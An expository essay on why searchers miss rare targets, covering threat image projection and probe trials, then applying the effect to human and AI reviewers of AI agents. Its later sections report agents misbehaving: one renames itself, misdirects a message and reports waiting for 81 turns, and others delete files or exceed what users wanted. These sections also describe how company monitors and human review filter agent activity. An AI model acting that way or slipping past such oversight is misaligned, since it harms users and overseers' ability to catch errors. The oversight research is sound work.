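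The novices who had studied safe objects told dangerous bags from harmless ones better than those who had studied dangerous objects. Their d' was 1.34, compared with 0.81, for bags in which at most one safe item had appeared in the training. But both of these groups tended to answer that a bag contained the kind of object they had studied, so people trained on safe objects leaned towards "safe". Half the test bags contained a threat. Almost none do at a checkpoint, so that tendency could grow stronger there and cancel some of the improvement.

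## Adding synthetic targets

An organisation that cannot change how rare real targets are can add known ones, called synthetic targets, to the searchers' work. These might be stored X-rays of guns, mammograms from women with confirmed cancer, or machined parts cracked on purpose. They raise experienced prevalence, which is how often a searcher meets any target, real or synthetic, without making real targets more common. The organisation also knows where the synthetic targets are, so it can tell searchers which ones they missed.

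Researchers first added artificial signals to the work of radar watchers and inspectors in the 1960s, hoping to improve detection of real ones. Radar signals were brief, so an artificial one mainly had to keep the watcher attentive. A synthetic gun in a bag may also affect how long officers search, where they look first and how readily they call something a gun, so the method needs separate trials in baggage screening.

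### Bursts of common targets

In the 2007 baggage experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and their colleagues, the remedy that worked was to interrupt the search with short blocks in which targets were common. According to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), people practised on 300 simulated bags, half of them containing a weapon, and then searched 1,000 bags at 2 per cent prevalence without feedback. Ten blocks of 40 bags interrupted this search, with a weapon in half the bags and feedback on each answer.

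With the bursts, people's miss rate was no higher for rare weapons than for common ones. They also raised more false alarms, and d' stayed about the same, so they were more willing to report a weapon but no better at recognising one. The method took a lot of extra time, because the experimenters added 400 bags, 200 of them with weapons, to help people find 20 rare weapons.

Evans's cytologists and the newly trained airport officers were also given bursts of trials with common targets. According to Chen and Howe, both groups became more liberal during the burst and stayed more liberal in the low-prevalence trials that followed. Unlike the people in the 2007 experiment, they also had a higher d'. Chen and Howe suggest that a burst can restore sensitivity only in tasks where rarity had reduced it. Practice may also have helped the officers.

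It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. Chen and Howe say it wears off over a few dozen trials, but in Wolfe's skin study, a block of 80 pictures with feedback still influenced people's answers more than two hours later. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone judging a single mole only needs a criterion, whereas someone searching a bag also has to decide when to stop. A run of empty bags might quickly bring back the habit of stopping early. No experiment described here has tested this explanation.

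Hospitals could use bursts as a warm-up if the effect lasted. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a short, high-prevalence search with feedback as a "booster shot" that worked "at least for a while", and suggests that radiologists might do one before starting work. They would need several a day if the effect fades within a few dozen images.

### Catch trials in place of a second reader

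Chen and Howe wanted to keep the prevalence that readers experience high all the time. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each screening mammogram, and if they disagree, a third decides. Chen and Howe asked whether the second reader's time would be better spent on known targets, which they called catch trials.

In their first experiment, people looked for a faint letter T on a noisy background and ignored a similar L. The T appeared in 4 per cent of the images. In one condition, seven pairs of observers worked as the radiologists do, with a reviewer to settle disagreements. In the other, a single observer searched each image, but the experimenters added enough images containing a T to raise prevalence to 44 per cent. Observers got feedback only on the added images. They knew about these images and their purpose, because a hospital could not hide such a scheme from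 its radiologists.

Chen and Howe estimated the odds of each difference by repeatedly resampling their data.

| Difference with catch trials, compared with two readers | Estimated odds that it is real |
|---|---|
| More liberal criterion | 11 to 1 |
| Higher hit rate | 9 to 1 |
| Higher false alarm rate | 6 to 1 |
| Higher d' | 3 to 1 |

In a second experiment, the targets were blurred discs that looked more like malignant tumours, and the distractors were discs with sharp edges. Catch trials raised both hits and false alarms, and sensitivity was about the same as with two readers. Chen and Howe had hoped to go on to a large clinical trial, but decided they could not recommend one.

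Their result is less discouraging for synthetic targets than it sounds, because the catch trials were compared with using a second reader. When only one person searches an image, nobody else can find what that person misses. Suppose each observer independently finds 70 per cent of targets and each reviewer confirms 90 per cent of the correct finds. Double reading would then catch 87 per cent of targets, while the catch-trial procedure, in which either of two reviewers could confirm a find, would catch 69 per cent. The single observers made up for that disadvantage, so the catch trials probably changed their searching a good deal. However, seven pairs are too few to establish that the two procedures are equally good.

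Adding catch trials saved no time compared with using two readers. Raising prevalence from 4 to 44 per cent takes about 71 added targets for every 100 real images. Observers also searched longer before saying "absent", averaging 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. Based on average response times, the initial reading of 100 real images would take about 46 minutes with catch trials and 44 minutes with two readers.

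### Probes spread through the search

Adding fewer synthetic targets can also reduce misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports four experiments that Becker, Rodriguez and two colleagues published in January 2026. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 per cent of which contained a T. Each student did the search once on its own and once with 50 extra displays. Some students saw the extra displays in a single block, and half of those displays contained a T. For the others, the extra displays were probes, which all contained a T and appeared at random points in the search. After each extra display, students saw whether it had contained a T and, if so, where.

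Students found more of the real targets with either arrangement, and there was no reliable difference between the two. But the scattered probes included 50 synthetic targets and the block only 25, so overall prevalence was 25 per cent with scattering and about 17 per cent with the block. The experiment therefore can't show that a scattered target helps as much as one in a block.

Scattered probes never take the searcher away from real work for long, and they can reveal when someone's performance drops during a shift.

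#### Probes help with the targets they resemble

In the second experiment, 160 students looked for two targets at once, a T and an O, among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10 per cent of the 150 real displays. The researchers again added 50 probes but varied how many contained each letter.

| Probes with this letter, out of 50 | Prevalence of this letter, counting probes | Change in its hit rate (standard deviations) |
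|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | −0.16 |
| 10 | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.70 |
| 40 | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 50 | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Students missed a letter less often the more it had appeared in the probes. If it had never appeared, they missed it slightly more often than without probes, but that difference could be chance. Probes that showed only the other letter made the missing letter a little rarer overall, because the same 15 real targets were spread over 200 displays instead of 150. They also made it much rarer relative to the other letter. Similarly, an airport that projected only guns would make knives a smaller share of everything its officers found.

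The 2007 baggage experiments had already suggested that the kind of target matters. Chen and Howe report that putting a water bottle in 44 per cent of bags did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1 per cent. But when people were looking for any tool, a common tool helped them find a rare one. The second result is less certain, because *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists adding common targets among the remedies that failed in 2007.

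The bursts in 2007 did help people find guns and knives that had not appeared in the bursts, so a synthetic target need not be an exact copy of the real one. We still don't know how far the benefit spreads within a category such as weapons. Results with letters are a poor guide because the T and O were chosen to be as different as possible, whereas a pistol and a rifle share many features, and people can also search for a category.

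#### Better guidance, but not clearly longer searches

The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 students as they looked for the same two letters in larger displays of 24 items. One letter appeared in 80 per cent of the probes and the other in 20 per cent. Students found 68.0 per cent of the real targets without probes and 75.6 per cent with them.

About 70 per cent of the fall in misses came from targets that students never looked at. These misses fell from 17.8 to 12.5 per cent of the displays with a target. The probes seem to have improved guidance, as students' first dozen or so glances on displays without a target went more often to items resembling the commonly probed letter. If that letter was a T, for example, they looked at Ls before Qs. Students were not reliably better at recognising a target once they had looked at it.

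Students did not search for longer, though. Before answering "absent", they looked at about 16.8 items with probes and 16.5 without, and their response times did not differ reliably.

In the other three experiments, probes did slow "absent" answers, which suggests a higher quitting threshold. The average rose from 2.76 to 2.99 seconds in the first experiment, and by about 0.15 and 0.13 seconds in the second and fourth. The researchers think the third experiment showed no such change because the eye tracker may have made students careful even without probes, and because the larger displays made response times too variable to show a small change. They conclude that probes may lengthen searches but can help even when they don't. The second experiment supports this, because students searched longer with probes but did not find the letter that never appeared in the probes any more often.

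#### Feedback and false alarms

The fourth experiment tested whether probes need feedback to work. Of 81 students, 43 received feedback on the probes, and the other 38 saw probes that looked just like ordinary displays. The probes raised the hit rate from 68.7 to 74.4 per cent overall, and the benefit did not depend reliably on feedback. The researchers infer that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common.

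Feedback may still help. Without it, students missed about 30 per cent of the probes, and a missed probe cannot make targets seem more common. Students with feedback also found more targets overall (75.1 per cent against 68.0 per cent). But that comparison includes the search without probes, in which neither group received feedback, so some of the difference may have existed from the start.

False alarms did not rise detectably in any of the four experiments. The researchers take this as a sign that sensitivity improved, but false alarms were so rare that they could not calculate d' or c. In the fourth experiment, a small shift in criterion could explain the higher hit rate if the false alarm rate had also risen, for example from 1.0 to 1.5 per cent. Such a rise would mean less than one extra false alarm per student, which the experiment could have missed. The eye movements are better evidence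 of improved sensitivity, since a more liberal criterion would not by itself make people look at the right objects sooner.

### Known images on a labelling platform

Epping and colleagues tested the idea on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts. Two-thirds of the images needed labels, and 20 per cent of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, which participants saw after judging each image. Blasts appeared in 20 per cent of the known images for some participants and in half for others. Some participants answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast.

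The images that needed labels had the same prevalence in every group. When 20 per cent of the known images showed blasts, individuals missed about 35 to 40 per cent of blasts and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 per cent of the other cells. When half the known images showed blasts, misses fell, false alarms rose, and the two error rates became much closer, although prevalence across all the images people saw rose only from 20 to 30 per cent.

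Prize money, as well as prevalence, may have changed the participants' criterion. The platform awarded prizes, from $30 for first place down to $1, only for performance on the known images. Participants could not tell which images were known until they had answered, so their best strategy was to judge every image by the criterion that suited the known ones. If half of the known images were blasts, that meant saying "blast" more readily. The experiment shows that a platform can change its workers' criterion through its choice of known images, but it doesn't separate the effect of seeing more blasts from the effect of the prizes.

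#### Correcting the crowd's estimates

Known images also let a platform correct bias after people have answered. Epping and colleagues fitted a formula that turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, f(p):

ln[f(p)/(1 − f(p))] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

A positive β raises every probability, and α spreads the probabilities out or draws them together. The researchers chose both values to make the answers for the known images as accurate as possible, then applied them to the other images.

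When 20 per cent of the known images were blasts, correcting each person's answers separately raised individual misses to almost 60 per cent and lowered false alarms to about 3 per cent. The researchers counted any probability below 50 per cent as "not a blast", and if only a fifth of cells are blasts, an accurate probability for a doubtful cell is often below that.

Averaging nine people's corrected answers did not solve the problem, because an average discards some of the evidence. Suppose nine people each put the chance of a blast at 36 per cent, above the usual 20 per cent. The average is 36 per cent, but if their evidence were independent, the combined chance would be over 99 per cent. The evidence behind real judgments overlaps, so the true chance is below 99 per cent. Even so, about three-quarters of the cells with averages between 29 and 43 per cent were blasts.

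The researchers therefore applied the formula again, to the averages. With this correction, the crowd missed about 9 per cent of blasts and raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of other cells. Crowds of nine who had answered yes or no missed 28 per cent of blasts. In 1,000 images with 200 blasts, the corrected crowd would miss about 18 blasts and raise about 24 false alarms, while the yes-or-no crowd would miss about 56 blasts. The corrected estimate also improved as the crowd grew, unlike a vote among judges who are reluctant to answer yes.

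#### What models learn from the labels

Companies use such labels to train AI models, so Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them on new images with reliable answers. The networks largely reproduced the labellers' errors. Those trained on yes-or-no labels from the group with few known blasts missed 24 per cent of blasts, compared with 28 per cent in the labels themselves. Of the networks trained on that group's labels, those trained on the corrected crowd estimates missed the fewest. The networks' probabilities were less accurate than those in their training labels, so a company might also have to correct the model's output.

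The study used one kind of image and never tested a prevalence below 20 per cent. Corrections may be harder to fit when targets are very rare, because they depend on having enough known targets.

### How realistic projected threats are

Synthetic targets are of little use if searchers learn to spot signs that they are fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) studied this problem at a large European airport in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Officers have reported that they sometimes notice a projected threat because it looks artificial. It may seem to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe (a "placement artefact"), or lie at an odd angle when everything else in the tray is neatly lined up (an "alignment artefact").

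Riz à Porta and colleagues took 600 projected images from the airport's machines and showed them, with and without the threat, to 83 officers. Other officers had already rated how artificial each image looked. Alignment artefacts made threats easier to find, but placement artefacts had no measurable effect. The researchers suggest that an unusual angle draws an officer's attention before the officer has recognised the object, but an officer must notice a bomb before seeing that it passes through a shoe.

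Alignment artefacts appeared in almost one image in six. According to the researchers' statistical model, removing an artefact would raise the miss rate for that image by 6.5 percentage points. Averaged over all images, this would raise the airport's miss rate for projected threats by about 1.1 points, from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. Officers cannot have been relying mainly on these artefacts, because they found 88 per cent of the threats.

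The choice of bags distorts the scores more. The system often projects threats into nearly empty trays, where they are easy to find, while a terrorist would probably choose a full bag. When the researchers left out images with few other objects, the detection rate was about ten points lower. Artefacts were also less common in fuller bags, appearing in 6 per cent of images of at least medium complexity compared with 24 per cent of all images. Projecting more threats into fuller bags would therefore make the images harder and more realistic. Software can estimate how cluttered a bag is, though an airport would have to adjust the software for its own machines.

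These estimates come from existing single-view X-rays, not from a trial in which the researchers added or removed artefacts. Newer scanners that show several views or a rotatable three-dimensional image may produce different artefacts.

### Whether TIP finds more real threats

The laboratory trials give good reason to expect that threat image projection (TIP) helps officers find real weapons, but there is little direct evidence that it does. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research by Catchpole and colleagues, who reported that threat detection improved at airports that had adopted TIP compared with those that had not. Officers also said it made the work more engaging. Airports that adopt TIP may differ in other ways, such as how they train their staff, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

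High scores on projected threats don't show that projection helps officers find real ones, since officers may learn the images in the library. Covert tests with real objects would be a better measure. An airport could assign officers at random to different rates of projection and compare how often they find the testers' weapons. But if officers normally find 79 per cent, as in the European covert tests, the airport would need about 940 tests in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 84 per cent. That is far more than Buser and colleagues could analyse from four years at one airport. The United States also restricts performance data from TIP, which makes outside research difficult.

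### Choosing and adding synthetic targets

The probe experiments suggest that a library should cover every kind of target that matters and include the rarest kinds often enough for searchers to expect them. If a factory seeds only scratched parts, this may not help its inspectors detect cracks. The synthetic targets should also vary in difficulty, because searchers who find only easy ones may learn to stop early. The organisation should replace the targets regularly so that nobody can score well from memory.

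The number of synthetic targets depends on the prevalence the organisation wants. If it adds k target items for each real item, prevalence rises from p to (p + k)/(1 + k). To reach a prevalence of q, it therefore needs:

k = (q − p)/(1 − q)

If real targets are extremely rare, reaching a prevalence of 3 per cent takes about 3 added items per 100 real ones, 10 per cent takes 11, 25 per cent takes 33 and 50 per cent takes 100. Threat image projection (TIP) avoids most of this extra work by projecting threats into bags that officers would inspect anyway. The laboratory trials described here raised experienced prevalence to between about 16 and 44 per cent, far above the 1 to 4 per cent common at airports. The airport rate may still help a lot because real weapons are so rare, but these trials do not show how much.

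Searchers should usually get feedback on synthetic targets, especially those they miss. The mix of items with feedback also matters, because feedback on a stream with few targets can make people more conservative. Searchers don't need to be deceived about any of this, since Chen and Howe told participants exactly why they had added the extra targets and the participants' criterion still shifted.

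An image set that keeps searchers alert is poorly suited to measuring their performance, so Epping and colleagues recommend keeping a separate monitoring set with the same prevalence as the real work. At very low prevalence, this set must be very large to include enough targets. Planting cases among ordinary patients, as Evans and colleagues did, takes years to give a precise result.

Every synthetic target also has to be removed, whether or not the searcher finds it. A projected gun is easy to remove from a screen, but if an inspector passes a planted cracked part, someone has to pull it from the line before it reaches a customer. A serial number that the inspector cannot see would make this possible. In a hospital, a fictitious patient must not be given a real appointment or counted in the cancer statistics. As with TIP, the searcher also has to check the item again once the synthetic target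 is gone.

Searchers may also assume that any target they find is a test, since synthetic targets can outnumber real ones by thousands to one. The immediate message in TIP helps prevent this. Without such a message, a searcher might treat a real target as another exercise and respond too slowly.

The biggest drawback may be false alarms. Suppose searchers have a d' of 2 and synthetic targets lower their criterion from 1 to 0.5. Their miss rate falls from 50 to 31 per cent, and their false alarm rate rises from 2.3 to 6.7 per cent. At a prevalence of 0.5 per cent, they would raise about 46 more false alarms for each additional target found. At the rate at which American officers find guns, they would stop about 31,000 more harmless bags for each additional gun. Better guidance towards likely targets would avoid many of these false alarms, so an organisation that tries synthetic targets needs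 to count false alarms on its real items as well as hits on its synthetic ones.

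## Reviewing AI agents whose errors are uncommon

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as changing a program or answering a patient's message, and people often check the work before it takes effect. If the agent rarely makes mistakes, its reviewer is in much the same position as an airport security officer, because almost everything they both examine is fine.

The claim that these reviewers miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer is an inference from other kinds of search. Researchers have directly tested how well people review AI output by planting errors in it and counting the errors people missed. But none of the studies of human reviewers described here varied the error rate and counted the misses. The closest is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), which varies whether people see one, three or five AI errors but measures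 how willing they are to use the AI afterwards.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the low-prevalence effect to AI output, arguing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. The paper is theoretical and contains no new data on reviewers. The effect has appeared in so many tasks, including the image labelling that Epping and colleagues studied, that it would be surprising if reviewers of AI output were immune, but the size of the effect is much harder to predict.

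### How many errors escape

The share of outputs with an escaped error (one that passes review and reaches the user) is the error rate times the miss rate. If an agent's error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent while the reviewer's miss rate rises from 12 to 30 per cent, the share of outputs with an escaped error falls from 1.2 to 0.3 per cent. The two miss rates come from the mammography study and are only illustrative.

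| In 10,000 outputs | Errors | Escaped errors | Share of outputs with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate 10%, miss rate 12% | 1,000 | 120 | 1.2% |
| Error rate 1%, miss rate still 12% | 100 | 12 | 0.12% |
| Error rate 1%, miss rate 30% | 100 | 30 | 0.3% |

The better agent makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that get past the reviewer falls only to a quarter. Users are still much better off. Even if the reviewer approved everything unread, only 1 per cent of outputs would contain an error, less than the 1.2 per cent that got past a fairly careful reviewer of the worse agent.

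The radiologists' miss rates come from prevalences of 50 and about 1 per cent, a much wider gap than in the example. With the miss rates from the road-hazard experiment at 10 and 1 per cent prevalence (36.6 and 56.9 per cent), escaped errors would instead fall from 3.7 to 0.57 per cent, or about sixfold.

A company that tests its reviewers on material with many errors can therefore overestimate how well they protect users. In the first example, reviewers would catch 88 per cent of errors in a test where a tenth of the outputs were wrong, but only 70 per cent in daily work with the better agent.

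Better agents also tend to get more work. Naito points out that failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If the miss rate stayed at 12 per cent, the better agent could do ten times as much work before escaped errors exceeded the original 120, but only four times as much if the miss rate rose to 30 per cent.

### Errors with no fixed appearance

An airport officer knows roughly what a gun looks like, but an error in an AI agent's work may be a wrong figure, a deleted file or a missing warning. The reviewer therefore has no single picture to search for and few visual cues to narrow the search.

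Omissions are especially hard to catch because there is nothing on the page to notice. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied clinical notes that AI systems write after listening to a consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up between 54 and 86 per cent of all errors in such notes. Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges, models that check a note against the transcript, would score a flawed note below the same note without the flaw. On a scale where 0.5 is chance level, the judges' results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

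For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found a similar weakness in AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

Fox and colleagues improved detection by having the AI first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which replaces an open question with a search for known targets. The more sensitive of their two versions still missed most notes with omissions, flagging 36.9 per cent of them, and raised false alarms on 6.2 per cent of complete notes.

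Errors in an agent's action log can also be hard to spot because each step may look fine on its own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only the later turns would see an agent waiting for a reply and miss the earlier error.

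Wang and colleagues had an AI model trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the visible symptom followed after a median of another 67 per cent of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure. A careful reader could have caught many of these errors early, but only by connecting steps that were far apart. The study included only failed runs, so it does not show how often agents fail.

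The reviewer may get feedback much later still. A faulty program can run for months before the fault causes a problem, and whoever finds the fault may never tell the person who approved the program. Like a screening officer who has missed a gun, the reviewer may go on believing that the check was good enough.

People also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged whether 125 agent actions were risky, and their agreement was only moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When the standard is this vague and feedback is this scarce, rarity might even make reviewers more willing to call an action risky, as it made people more willing to call dots blue. The low-prevalence effect is therefore more likely for plain mistakes, such as a wrong figure, than for judgments of risk.

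### Planted errors in AI output

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not address signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth described a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

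On average, the physicians missed 66.6 per cent of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At least 65 per cent missed each error, and 35 to 45 per cent sent the faulty message without any edits, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. So for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the error in.

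Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were sound. This is possible, but the study didn't test it, because no group saw a higher share of faulty drafts. Errors were also not rare, appearing in 22 per cent of the drafts. Fox and colleagues reported that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so the difficulty with omissions may be specific to AI reviewers.

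In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of the correct assessments. This gives a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so the experts were conservative about flagging errors and poor at telling them from correct assessments. They also did not always correct the errors they spotted, since they rarely revised their own ratings.

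Agent errors are even more common in other studies of people who review agents than in the one with physicians. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), each person judged 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the agent should have done. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) compares programming tasks in which the agent's code has no defect, a blatant defect, or a silent defect that passes the visible checks.

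Short sessions make it hard to study how people review agents that rarely err. Each of the 80 volunteers in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) made 12 decisions. If errors appeared at random in 1 per cent of actions, 89 per cent of such sessions would contain none. Testing the low-prevalence effect at that rate would require far longer sessions or thousands of volunteers.

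### How often people inspect what agents do

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier figure of 93 per cent. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of requests if one in 100 were dangerous. Users do seem to examine plans more closely than permission requests, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents.

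Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) caught it. The detection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The low-prevalence effect would predict this decline, because someone who has approved 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another. But fatigue could also explain it, as could differences between testers if those who clicked through quickly also saw more requests. Every tester saw exactly one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot separate these causes. The testers were also not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product.

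The change let an AI classifier judge most actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers had caught only six, or 5 per cent, of the 116 it allowed. A person who reviewed only the commands it allowed would therefore have added little protection in this test, even before getting used to seeing almost nothing dangerous.

Many users do not review an agent's actions at all, so they miss errors regardless of how common those errors are. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents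 damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these incidents, and requests that did not make clear what the command would do contributed to 31.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from company reports that less than 0.01 per cent of the activity of AI companies' own agents reaches human safety review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after further automatic filtering. Problems are presumably more common among those 50 than in agent activity as a whole. As with parts that a machine has already rejected, the reviewers' performance on these transcripts is weak evidence of how well they would find the errors the monitors missed.

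### How much checking is worthwhile

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should check a draft to minimize the total time spent on checking, repairs and escaped errors. The model treats checking as a search in which the reviewer can find an error at any moment. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average number of minutes it takes to find one.

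Let q be the share of drafts with an error, R the minutes needed to repair an error found in review, and C the minutes that an escaped error costs later. Catching an error therefore saves C − R minutes. After V minutes of checking, the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is q × e^(−V/k), and another minute finds such an error with a probability of about 1/k. Checking is worthwhile until the next minute saves less than a minute on average, which gives:

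V = k ln(q/q0), where q0 = k/(C − R)

If the error rate q is below q0, the best checking time is zero. With k = 5, R = 10 and C = 600 minutes, q0 is 5/590, or about 0.85 per cent.

| Error rate (q) | Best checking time | Miss rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 2.8% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 28% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
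| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

The reviewer's miss rate rises tenfold as the error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent, so the share of drafts with an escaped error does not change. Drury and Addison thought that their glass inspectors behaved in much the same way. The better agent saves the reviewer 11.5 minutes a draft, but users see no improvement until its error rate drops below q0. This happens without fatigue or any other human weakness, because the reviewer in the model makes the best use of the time.

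An organisation can reduce escaped errors by making checking faster, for example by having the agent link each figure to its source. Reducing k from 5 to 2.5 minutes halves both q0 and the share of escaped errors. The organisation can also make sure that reviewers account for the full cost of an escaped error. A reviewer who never hears about escaped errors might act as if each cost 60 minutes instead of 600. Then q0 would be 10 per cent, and the reviewer would not check an agent with a 10 per cent error rate at all.

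Trusting an agent too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. Suppose the true error rate is 10 per cent but the reviewer believes it is 1 per cent. The reviewer checks each draft for 0.8 minutes, and 8.5 per cent of drafts go out with an error. Including the time lost later to those errors, this wastes 33.5 minutes a draft compared with the best checking time. If the reviewer instead believes the rate is 10 per cent when it is 1 per cent, the loss is only about 7 minutes a draft.

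The model assumes that a draft has at most one important error, that reviewers raise no false alarms, and that they decide in advance how long to check. If they instead stop at the first error, escaped errors are no longer constant. They are 0.77 per cent at an error rate of 10 per cent and 0.60 per cent at an error rate of 30 per cent. The logarithmic formula holds only if errors turn up at a steady rate. Lijo did not test the model on people.

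### An AI reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested two of its predictions on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' financial reports. Each brief was either correct or had one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 per cent of briefs were wrong.

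When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. The formula predicts a gradual increase, but in 96 per cent of reviews the reviewer checked either nothing or everything. It checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews at a stated rate of 2 per cent, and always checked everything at rates of 10 per cent or higher.

Lijo then gave the reviewer 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30 per cent, which implies 12 briefs with errors. When he stated the correct rate, no wrong figure got through. When he said the rate was 3 per cent, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and wrong figures got through in nine briefs (22.5 per cent of all the briefs, or three-quarters of the 12). Telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference, and wrong figures still got through in seven briefs (17.5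 per cent).

The reviewer missed more errors only because it checked less. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. In visual search terms, the false belief lowered the reviewer's quitting threshold but did not change its criterion.

The experiment changed the reviewer's expected error rate while the actual rate stayed at 30 per cent. It therefore resembles the studies that changed radiologists' expectations more than those that made targets rare. It used planted errors and one model, whose instructions stated the costs. Lijo also notes that it cannot show how many errors are missed when errors are rare, because no brief was wrong at the 2 per cent rate and only one was wrong at the 5 per cent rate.

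Each review took place in a separate session, so the reviewer could not get used to a long run of correct briefs. An AI reviewer used in this way has no experience of how common errors are, so only its instructions and training can lead it to expect few. One that remembered earlier reviews might behave differently. For now, the practical lesson is to be careful about telling an AI reviewer that the agent is reliable.

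### Seeded errors

Synthetic targets in AI output are usually called seeded errors or canaries. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors to check whether overseers catch them, and giving those who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. Pistillo and colleagues propose that governments ask AI companies what share of seeded flaws gets past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. They cite as precedents threat image projection and the rule that American clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them.

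According to Pistillo and colleagues, no one has published such a test of the human reviewers who work behind the monitors at these companies. If people read 50 transcripts out of tens of millions, an error planted at random will almost never reach them, so a single overall figure would mainly measure the monitors. To measure human review, the company also has to plant errors among the transcripts that people read and report those results separately.

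Even with seeded errors, measuring one reviewer's miss rate takes time. A reasonably precise estimate requires about 80 seeded errors. A reviewer who checks 40 outputs a day, with seeded errors in 2 per cent of them, would need 100 working days to see that many. This is still far more practical than measuring an individual's miss rate in breast screening.

Seeded errors might also keep reviewers alert, as probe trials did in letter search, but adding enough of them would mean a lot of extra reading if each output takes several minutes to review. The benefit is also less certain for people who watch an agent while it works. In *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task* (Paavola and Moore, 2025), people watched a changing display for rare events, and some of them also had to respond to a flashing red circle. The extra task reduced the prevalence effect, but only because people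 missed more of the common events. The red circle did not resemble the events they were watching for, so seeded errors that look like an agent's real mistakes might work better.

#### Making them realistic

Real mistakes are hard to imitate. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of its classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, but only 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The two sets contained different kinds of error, and with only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for real actions could be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Still, testing only the artificial attempts would have given too optimistic an estimate of how well the classifier catches real mistakes.

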